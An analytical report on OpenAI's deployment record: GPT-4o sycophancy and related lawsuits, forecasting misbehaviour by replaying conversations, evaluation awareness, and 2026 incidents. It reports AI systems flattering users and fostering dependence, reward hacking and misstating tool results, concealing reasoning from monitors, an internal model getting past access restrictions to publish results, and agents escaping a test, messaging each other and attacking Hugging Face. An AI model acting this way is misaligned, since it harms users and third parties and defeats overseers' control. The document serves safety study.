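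### The harm that took months to see

OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that still had the fault. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

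Signs of a more serious problem had appeared in March. Altman and other executives received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company did not yet search for self-harm or psychological distress.

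The New York Times eventually found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't establish how common such crises are or that the chatbot caused each one, but they show how poorly ordinary feedback works for this kind of harm. Absurd praise for a cereal cafe is obvious in a single screenshot, whereas dependence builds up over weeks of messages that may each look friendly, and the person affected may value the conversations too much to complain. In the earlier calculation, the share of failures that users report is then close to zero, so the number of people harmed before the developer hears of it becomes very large.

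OpenAI had earlier warnings from a much smaller release. In 2020 the app Replika used OpenAI's technology to offer chatbot companions, and distraught users wrote that they needed the chatbots to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the underlying model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about eating disorders and suicide. She told reporters that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

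In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

It took a few days to discover the flattering tone, but at least five years to get from the first warning about dependence to a measurement of it across all users. In between, journalists and bereaved families did much of the work of uncovering it. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations only after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued it in August 2025. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI also admitted that its filters sometimes let harmful content through because they underestimated how serious it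 was.

### How many users showed signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed each of three kinds of warning sign in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then.

| Sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
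| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including less explicit suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added together because one person may appear in several of them. OpenAI also warned that a detector for something so rare will flag many people who are fine, and that better methods could change the estimates substantially. Most importantly, the table counts signs of distress whatever their cause. Many of these people would have been ill or suicidal without ChatGPT, and some may have received useful help from it.

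Real traffic is valuable for studying such conversations because they are rare. If one message in 10,000 shows possible psychosis or mania, a random sample of 3,000 messages has only about a 26% chance of containing any. But ChatGPT has so many users that even a small failure rate is serious. If it responded badly to 1% of the people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning, it would fail 12,000 people a week. Mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

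### The lawsuits

Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025). Four of the seven people the lawsuits concerned had died by suicide. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By June there were at least 18 cases (IBTimes UK, *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*).

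State governments then sued too, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October, each of the eight in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not fully independent.

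All these claims are still allegations. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in the Raine case and blamed misuse of ChatGPT. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed one suit over a murder-suicide to continue, but he was ruling on whether it duplicated another case, not on whether ChatGPT caused the deaths (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In May, it was still unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a product under product liability law, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

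The lawsuits mostly concern GPT-4o over many months, including its original launch in May 2024, so even if every plaintiff won, that would be little evidence about the four days in April. The suits are relevant to whether the public can tolerate the harm caused by releasing systems widely to learn from them. If even a few of the allegations are true, some of that harm was irreversible.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o

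OpenAI could undo the April update in about a day because it ran the model on its own servers, but removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether took six months.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusional ideas more. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. After they protested, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI was also under strong commercial pressure. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

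OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably still several hundred thousand people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some were already building their own versions. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

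One lawsuit concerns the period after GPT-4o's return. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, allege that the model advised her to reduce and then stop her epilepsy medication and to hide this from her doctors. She died the day before OpenAI retired the model, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations, thereby conceding that it had a better model while it still offered GPT-4o. Users' attachment to GPT-4o, which made it risky for some of them, had also made it harder to withdraw.

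### Did the repairs work?

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. It also used real-world scenarios to build tests of long conversations. Developers can use past conversations to forecast a new model's failures as well.

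OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80% compared with the August version. On one set of difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%. That comparison probably exaggerates the improvement because, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains, the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Clinicians who compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses, a smaller but still large improvement. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

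Independent researchers confirmed the direction of the change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudo-scientific ideas. For half of them, research assistants copied the messages by hand into the ChatGPT website to test what the public gets. On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, weighted by severity. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back.

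Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API, where researchers usually test models, as it did on the website. In GPT-5's API results, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The researchers took this as a warning that safety results go out of date quickly. Some of the reversal may have come from OpenAI fixing the model, since the company was updating GPT-5 at about that time.

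The fix is least certain to work in long conversations. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory worked with Common Sense Media to compare the two models, praised GPT-5's advice but said that it could not recognise harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability on its own long-conversation tests. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old, died in April 2026, two months after GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT. His family alleges that the chatbot reinforced troubling ideas about life and death over three months of conversation. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and that his parents say nobody alerted them.

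## Predicting a new model's failures from an older model's conversations

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on lessons from each release applying to the next. In June 2026 the company published the most direct measurement of this so far, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). The researchers took real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, had a newer model write the next reply, and compared the newer model's failures in this exercise with its failures after release.

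### Replaying old conversations

The method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another language model check each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
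5. After the release, apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

If 25 of 100,000 replayed conversations end in a hateful reply, for example, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.

The developer takes realistic requests from the older model's conversations and uses them to test the new model directly. The older model's mistakes hardly matter for this test, since the two models need not fail alike. The researchers also tested whether failure rates carry over from one model to the next, by comparing their forecasts with the simple guess that each failure would stay as common as it had been in the previous model.

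The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded ChatGPT's enterprise customers, API traffic, and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved producing content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate speech or help with self-harm, and most of the other nine were ways of misleading the user, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

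The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How good the forecasts were

These seven of the 20 categories include some of the best forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the worst.

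| Bad replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
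| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all the releases, half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed rate, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For an observed rate of 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast between 6.7 and 15.

Across the three model changes, 13 of the rates for forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. In the best-known result, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these shifts, while OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, correctly predicted 7.

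That gap is less impressive than it looks. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where every model passed every difficult prompt, so those prompts could not show a change in either direction. Nine of the 13 cases were retrospective. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, about as often as chance. The researchers could tell which changes were large only after the releases, so a developer looking at a forecast before launch doesn't yet know which group it belongs to, although a large predicted change is presumably more trustworthy than a small one.

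The simulation also failed to beat the simple guess that nothing would change. The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it had made the observed outcome. If a share *q* of replies turned out bad and the forecast was *p*, the penalty is

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers reversed its sign in every possible combination of categories and counted how many combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real data did. About 66% of them did (p = 0.66), so the study gives no support to the claim that simulation is better overall.

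Errors on common faults dominate this score. The simulation predicted the threefold rise in misstated tool results very accurately, while the simple guess missed it completely. But the simulation lost more on two other categories, untrue statements of fact and calculator hacking, than it gained on that one. When the researchers instead counted the categories in which each method had the smaller error, the simulation was closer than the simple guess in 8 of the 11 that had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that had changed less. They think the simulation has a built-in bias that reduces its accuracy most where there was little change to predict.

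The previous model's failure rates predicted the new model's as well as a sophisticated simulation did, which suggests that ordinary failures persist from one model to the next. But more than half of the rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between two models of the same series released about three months apart.

The simulation estimated GPT-5.4's rates better than the difficult prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). That would normally count as statistically significant, but Williams and colleagues warn against calling it confirmatory because, after seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected a mistake in how they had calculated the estimates from the difficult prompts. The correction made their own method look worse (it had been ahead in 8 of 9 categories, with p = 0.006), so there is little reason to suspect them of adjusting the analysis in its favor. The forecasts made before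 the release did not reach significance in this comparison (p = 0.13).

The paper gives a more candid account than the publicity. OpenAI's announcement compares the simulation with the simple guess only for categories that changed a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% success rate (12 out of 13) and does not mention the simple guess.

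### The calculator fault

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI found in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period. When the researchers ran their automatic search on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found this behaviour, so OpenAI could have found it before launch. This is encouraging because the old conversations contained no examples of it. However, this is a single case, found in hindsight, and calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

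For GPT-5.4, the simulation then underestimated the same fault 21-fold, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when 35.2 occurred. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the requests were then both correct, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

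So people's requests changed little enough between the two releases that old conversations were still useful, and the worst errors look like engineering problems that OpenAI can fix. But a company that relied on this forecast would have launched GPT-5.4 expecting calculator hacking to nearly disappear, when it actually tripled.

For emotional dependence, the simulation predicted a slight fall in the rate, but the rate rose about two and a half times. This error worries me more for its subject than its size, because the harm done by GPT-4o developed over weeks of conversation. The method replays only one reply at a time, so it cannot show how a user and a model change each other's behaviour. However, the researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement, so the missing turns may not explain this error.

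Forecasting is also difficult because the rates of misbehaviour within a single release often varied more from week to week than they did between one model and the next. Some of this variation probably arose because OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

OpenAI has kept using the method, but the record of checked forecasts has not grown much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model, called the simulation "still experimental" and its biases sometimes significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that by July the company had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with what happened. The company promised to make such comparisons a priority in future. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, it predicted 40% more forbidden sexual content than for GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad responses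 on mental health. It judged the increase in sexual content too small in absolute terms to affect the launch.

### Faults too rare to find

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, a fault that never appears in a sample of that size probably occurs in fewer than 0.0004% of conversations. The researchers could not claim a limit that low, because an automatic search may miss a fault that occurs only once or twice. They assumed that it would reliably detect one that occurred at least ten times.

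They also allowed for as many as ten unknown faults and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them, which leaves a risk of 0.5% for each. If a fault occurs at the rate *θ*, the expected number of cases in the sample is *λ* = 700,000 × *θ*. The chance of fewer than ten is then approximately

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} e^{-\lambda}\,\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}$$

This falls to 0.5% when *λ* is about 20, which corresponds to a rate of 20 in 700,000 (0.00286%), or about one reply in 35,000. The clean result rules out only new faults more common than that. A fault just below the limit would still occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies.

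The calculation assumes that the search never misses a fault with ten examples, and OpenAI's test of a different monitor gives some reason to doubt this. That monitor looks for misbehaviour by coding agents. OpenAI deleted a known category from its instructions and checked whether it still recognised the cases. OpenAI reported that the monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases at least the second-highest severity rating seen in practice. But it gave fewer than half of them the highest rating seen in practice, and human reviewers mainly read the cases with that rating.

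OpenAI doesn't expect the pre-release simulation to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. It would help to run more replays, or to replay the conversations most likely to provoke a failure and then correct the estimate for that selection. OpenAI's *Research and Releases* describes LASER, a tool for picking out conversations worth examining, which could make such a search more efficient. Testers would still need to attack the model on purpose.

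Failures that come with new abilities are even harder to predict. People rarely ask a model for something they know it can't do, so an old model's records contain few of the requests that a much more capable one will receive. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what models can do, and all four releases they studied came from one series within about seven months. Trager's worry that the step between models could become too large for lessons to transfer is therefore still untested.

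### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A second advantage of replaying real conversations is that the model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can make test results misleading. OpenAI had earlier trained its o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The company warned that part of the drop might have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

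Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for any reasoning about how people would grade or oversee it.

| Share of conversations | Real use | Replayed | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating on tasks |
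|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy says it is a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Scheming here means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. The copy recognised ordinary tests of ability just as easily, identifying at least 98.9% of them.

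The difference is large on every measure and is probably the study's best evidence for using real conversations. But the copy mostly recognized tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py, so better-written tests would close some of the gap without any public traffic. The 5% of real conversations that it mistook for tests were often students' homework or users trying out the model.

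Oddly, the replays produced fewer mentions of testing than real use did. A reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that models start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and that such events are rarer in a replay. If so, the replays miss some of the confusing situations in which models may also misbehave.

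### Replaying the work of coding agents

A chatbot's next reply is fairly easy to simulate, but a coding agent is harder because it may take hundreds of actions, each of which depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an untested model repeat those actions on live systems would also be risky. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the response to each action. When a judge, also a language model, had to pick the real record from a pair, it at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services, the share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

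This material came from about 120,000 records of work by OpenAI's own employees, not from the public, so internal use can also supply the conversations for a forecast.

The method had some success with GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicted more frequent serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff. However, OpenAI had taken some of the replayed work from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on an older model. The judge also spotted these simulations more easily, choosing them over the real record only 42% of the time.

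In September 2026, OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to simulate its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 Sol used that reasoning to judge misbehaviour. If the check on Astra worked in the same way, there could be fewer warnings partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since Astra also did better in other safety tests, but the forecasts can't be more reliable than the graders that count the failures.

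### Could public conversations do the same job?

OpenAI employees produced these results about OpenAI's models, using an OpenAI model as the grader. Independent teams can't repeat the main study because it uses private conversations, but the same researchers also tested a public substitute called WildChat.

WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the users agreed to let their anonymised chats be published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to forecast how often each model would misbehave. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing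 would give 50%.

That is surprisingly good for two- or three-year-old conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also reports that replaying WildChat conversations triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 about as often as real use did. An outsider with access to the model could in principle have found OpenAI's one new fault by replaying old public chats, without any conversations from a GPT-5 model.

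Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose modestly, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The grader had the most trouble recognising when a model was concealing its uncertainty, and the error for that behaviour roughly tripled.

Predictions from WildChat were much less accurate for faults connected with tools and long tasks, such as promising to work in the background, because most of its conversations were short. About two-thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors for six such categories at about 37 times those for the rest. This can't be the same measure as the 3.6-fold average, which includes all six, so only the direction of the difference is safe to use.

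Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. They don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about serious misbehaviour or because both scores mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts or poor judgement about what to refuse. Either way, a developer that only wants to know which of two models behaves better may not need users' conversations.

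WildChat depended on earlier releases, because its chats were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the users were volunteers who knew what would happen to their chats, and one collection was still useful for models released years later. For ordinary conversation, continued wide release therefore seems to make forecasts more precise but not to be necessary for making them. There is no public equivalent for coding agents, and the best available data comes from limited releases inside companies. OpenAI also needed its private data to find out how accurate forecasts from WildChat were, so outsiders who use a public collection still depend on a developer to check their forecasts.

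### Misuse in real conversations

Deployment simulation is less suited to discovering how people abuse a model. It measures how often the model complies with known kinds of harmful requests, but it omits API traffic and users who refuse to share their data. A careful criminal would probably use the API or refuse to share data. OpenAI had found medical spammers using GPT-3 by monitoring its customers, whether or not they were willing to help.

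*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another way to search real traffic. The method uses language models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to assess whether the chatbot caused it. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in such conversations as in others.

One conversation looked like a romance scam. The user wanted help rewriting increasingly desperate messages that asked another person for a gift card. ChatGPT first advised against asking for money, but later wrote a polished version. The search flagged the conversation only because it misclassified the distress in the messages as the user's own, and Sheahan calls the discovery fortunate. In another conversation, ChatGPT gave a user step-by-step advice on making a girl cry. The search found it because the user became anxious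 while waiting for her reply.

Both discoveries depended on the user seeming unhappy, but the person at risk was someone else. A swindler who gets a convincing letter has no reason to complain. The developer therefore probably hears about a much smaller share of misuse than of faults that annoy the user, such as the spreadsheet macro in Sheahan's study that deleted a user's data.

Better graders can find some of the misbehaviour that users don't report. In Sheahan's tests, GPT-5 was better at finding misbehaviour than o3, and o3 was better than o1, which was only about a year old at the time. A developer that keeps its records can search them again with each new model to learn more from a past release without exposing anyone else to harm.

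Developers can also search for some weaknesses without waiting for criminals to find them. In its work on GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. This kind of search can show that a safeguard fails, but not which abuses people will attempt.

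## The failures of 2026 in models not yet released

The public never had access to the model versions that caused OpenAI's most serious failures of 2026. The company disclosed two cases in July. In one, a model built for long tasks went against its instructions while employees were using it. In the other, hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped from a security test and broke into another company, Hugging Face. ChatGPT had been public for more than three and a half years by then, so if wide release gives early warning of dangerous faults, it should have given some warning of these.

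### A model that kept trying

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and a limited group of employees was using it under monitoring. OpenAI later described two of the incidents its tests had not predicted.

The first failure happened during a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told the model to report its results only inside the company, but the contest's instructions called for a public entry. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its access to the outside world and then publishing its results. Earlier models had given up when they met those restrictions. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen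 the idea, and six later record entries cited it. Nobody was harmed, but the incident shows how hard it is to take back even a small disclosure.

In the second incident, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was meant to solve itself. It kept trying after a security control blocked its first attempt, and it stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the control. OpenAI concluded that a long series of actions can have an unacceptable result even when each action looks harmless. A safeguard that approves or blocks one action at a time can miss the combined effect.

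OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It had found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, so it trained this model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it until the user has reviewed what the model is doing.

OpenAI checked the repairs by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gave no figures and admitted that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour. One of the missed actions was a command to end every process the model was allowed to end on the machine it was using. That rating seems too mild for this command, which only by luck timed out before it ran. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported several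 weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

Even so, this is a good record compared with the earlier cases. A small group of users found the faults, the known harm was slight, and OpenAI made repairs before more people got access. But other developers had to wait to learn from the faults. Transformer calculates in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* that OpenAI disclosed the contest incident at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, the company celebrated the model's mathematics without mentioning its misbehaviour.

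### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face to May, when OpenAI was training several research models it never intended to release. One of them, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, later did most of the damage.

OpenAI meant many of the agents in these training runs to work separately and without internet access. On 12 May one of them left a message for the others, and two weeks later one reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal service. The security staff who repaired it closed some of the weaknesses and unknowingly deleted the agents' messages. The managers in charge didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May, so OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity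 tests. By 8 July the agents were again communicating and using the internet.

The agents were working on a set of 898 difficult security tasks, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's customers get, because the company wanted to measure what its models could do. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that were stuck began to look for answers on other companies' systems.

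Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test material into a public collection. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. The agents then gained administrator control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion. According to OpenAI, the incident did not affect its customers' data.

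Most of the agents had already found the correct answers by cheating, but they had read online that the test also checked how an answer was found. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the incident was like a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight onto people who weren't even passengers. The model had been kept from the public, but the harm still reached people outside the company. A limited release is a low-risk way to learn only if the limits hold, though developers usually assume that it is low-risk.

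OpenAI also had time to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. Similarly, Microsoft knew about its chatbot's hostility for months but failed to correct it before launching Bing Chat.

Outsiders can check only part of this account. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine just the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Readers therefore have to rely largely on OpenAI's own report for what its staff knew in May and June, which matters most for judging whether the company could have prevented the attack.

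### Had earlier models given any warning?

This kind of failure was to some extent known before July 2026. The agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test, and researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems do this. They call it reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend. OpenAI gives the old example of a program that learned to circle the same targets in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Public models cheat too, so there was already reason to expect that a model under pressure to solve a task might look up the answer.

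Years of public use had revealed much less about how far a model would go. OpenAI says that when its previous models reached a restriction, they "would simply stop and return to the user". A developer watching them would have recorded good behaviour each time. But they may have behaved well only because they gave up easily, in which case a more persistent model would lose that good behaviour. This is the best evidence from 2026 that lessons from weaker models don't apply to stronger ones.

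It doesn't follow that anything changed suddenly inside the models. Suppose that a restriction holds for the first 50 attempts to get past it, and that a model gives up with probability *g* after each failure. The chance that it is still trying after 50 failures is

$$(1-g)^{50}$$

The last column of the table applies this to 1,200 agents, roughly the number that exchanged messages in July.

| Chance of giving up after each failure | Chance of still trying after 50 failures | Expected number of agents still trying, out of 1,200 |
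|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 6 |
| 5% | 8% | 92 |
| 2% | 36% | 437 |
| 1% | 61% | 726 |

The numbers are invented, and real agents influence one another. But the example illustrates how a very rare failure can become common as models become steadily less likely to give up. Someone who tried the first model once would almost certainly see it stop, but about six of 1,200 agents running that model would carry on. If agents can share what they find, one success may be enough for all of them.

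A developer that counted only successful escapes would have learned almost nothing from the first model. If it had measured how long each model kept trying, it could have seen the danger growing. So testing weaker models may well reveal useful warnings, but developers need experiments with long, frustrating tasks to find them. More short conversations with the public would not have helped much.

The two cases therefore support gradual exposure better than they support early wide release. Monitored internal use revealed the faults, and in the first case OpenAI repaired them in time. But the faults appeared in stronger, unreleased models, and public use of weaker ones had not shown how serious they would be.

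### The dispute over carry-over

OpenAI's case for learning from each release rests on its view, set out in March 2025, that AI progress is continuous. A month later, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumed, more cautiously, that AI's general abilities will not make large jumps if the inputs to its development, such as computing power and research effort, increase gradually. If this "approximate continuity" holds, developers can test their safety methods on today's systems and find the flaws before the stakes become too high.

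The assumption is that progress is continuous relative to inputs, not to time. If AI systems start to do much of the research, the inputs could grow so fast that several years of progress happens in a few months. Progress would still be continuous in DeepMind's sense, but people would have little time to learn from one system before the next arrived. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged this possibility.

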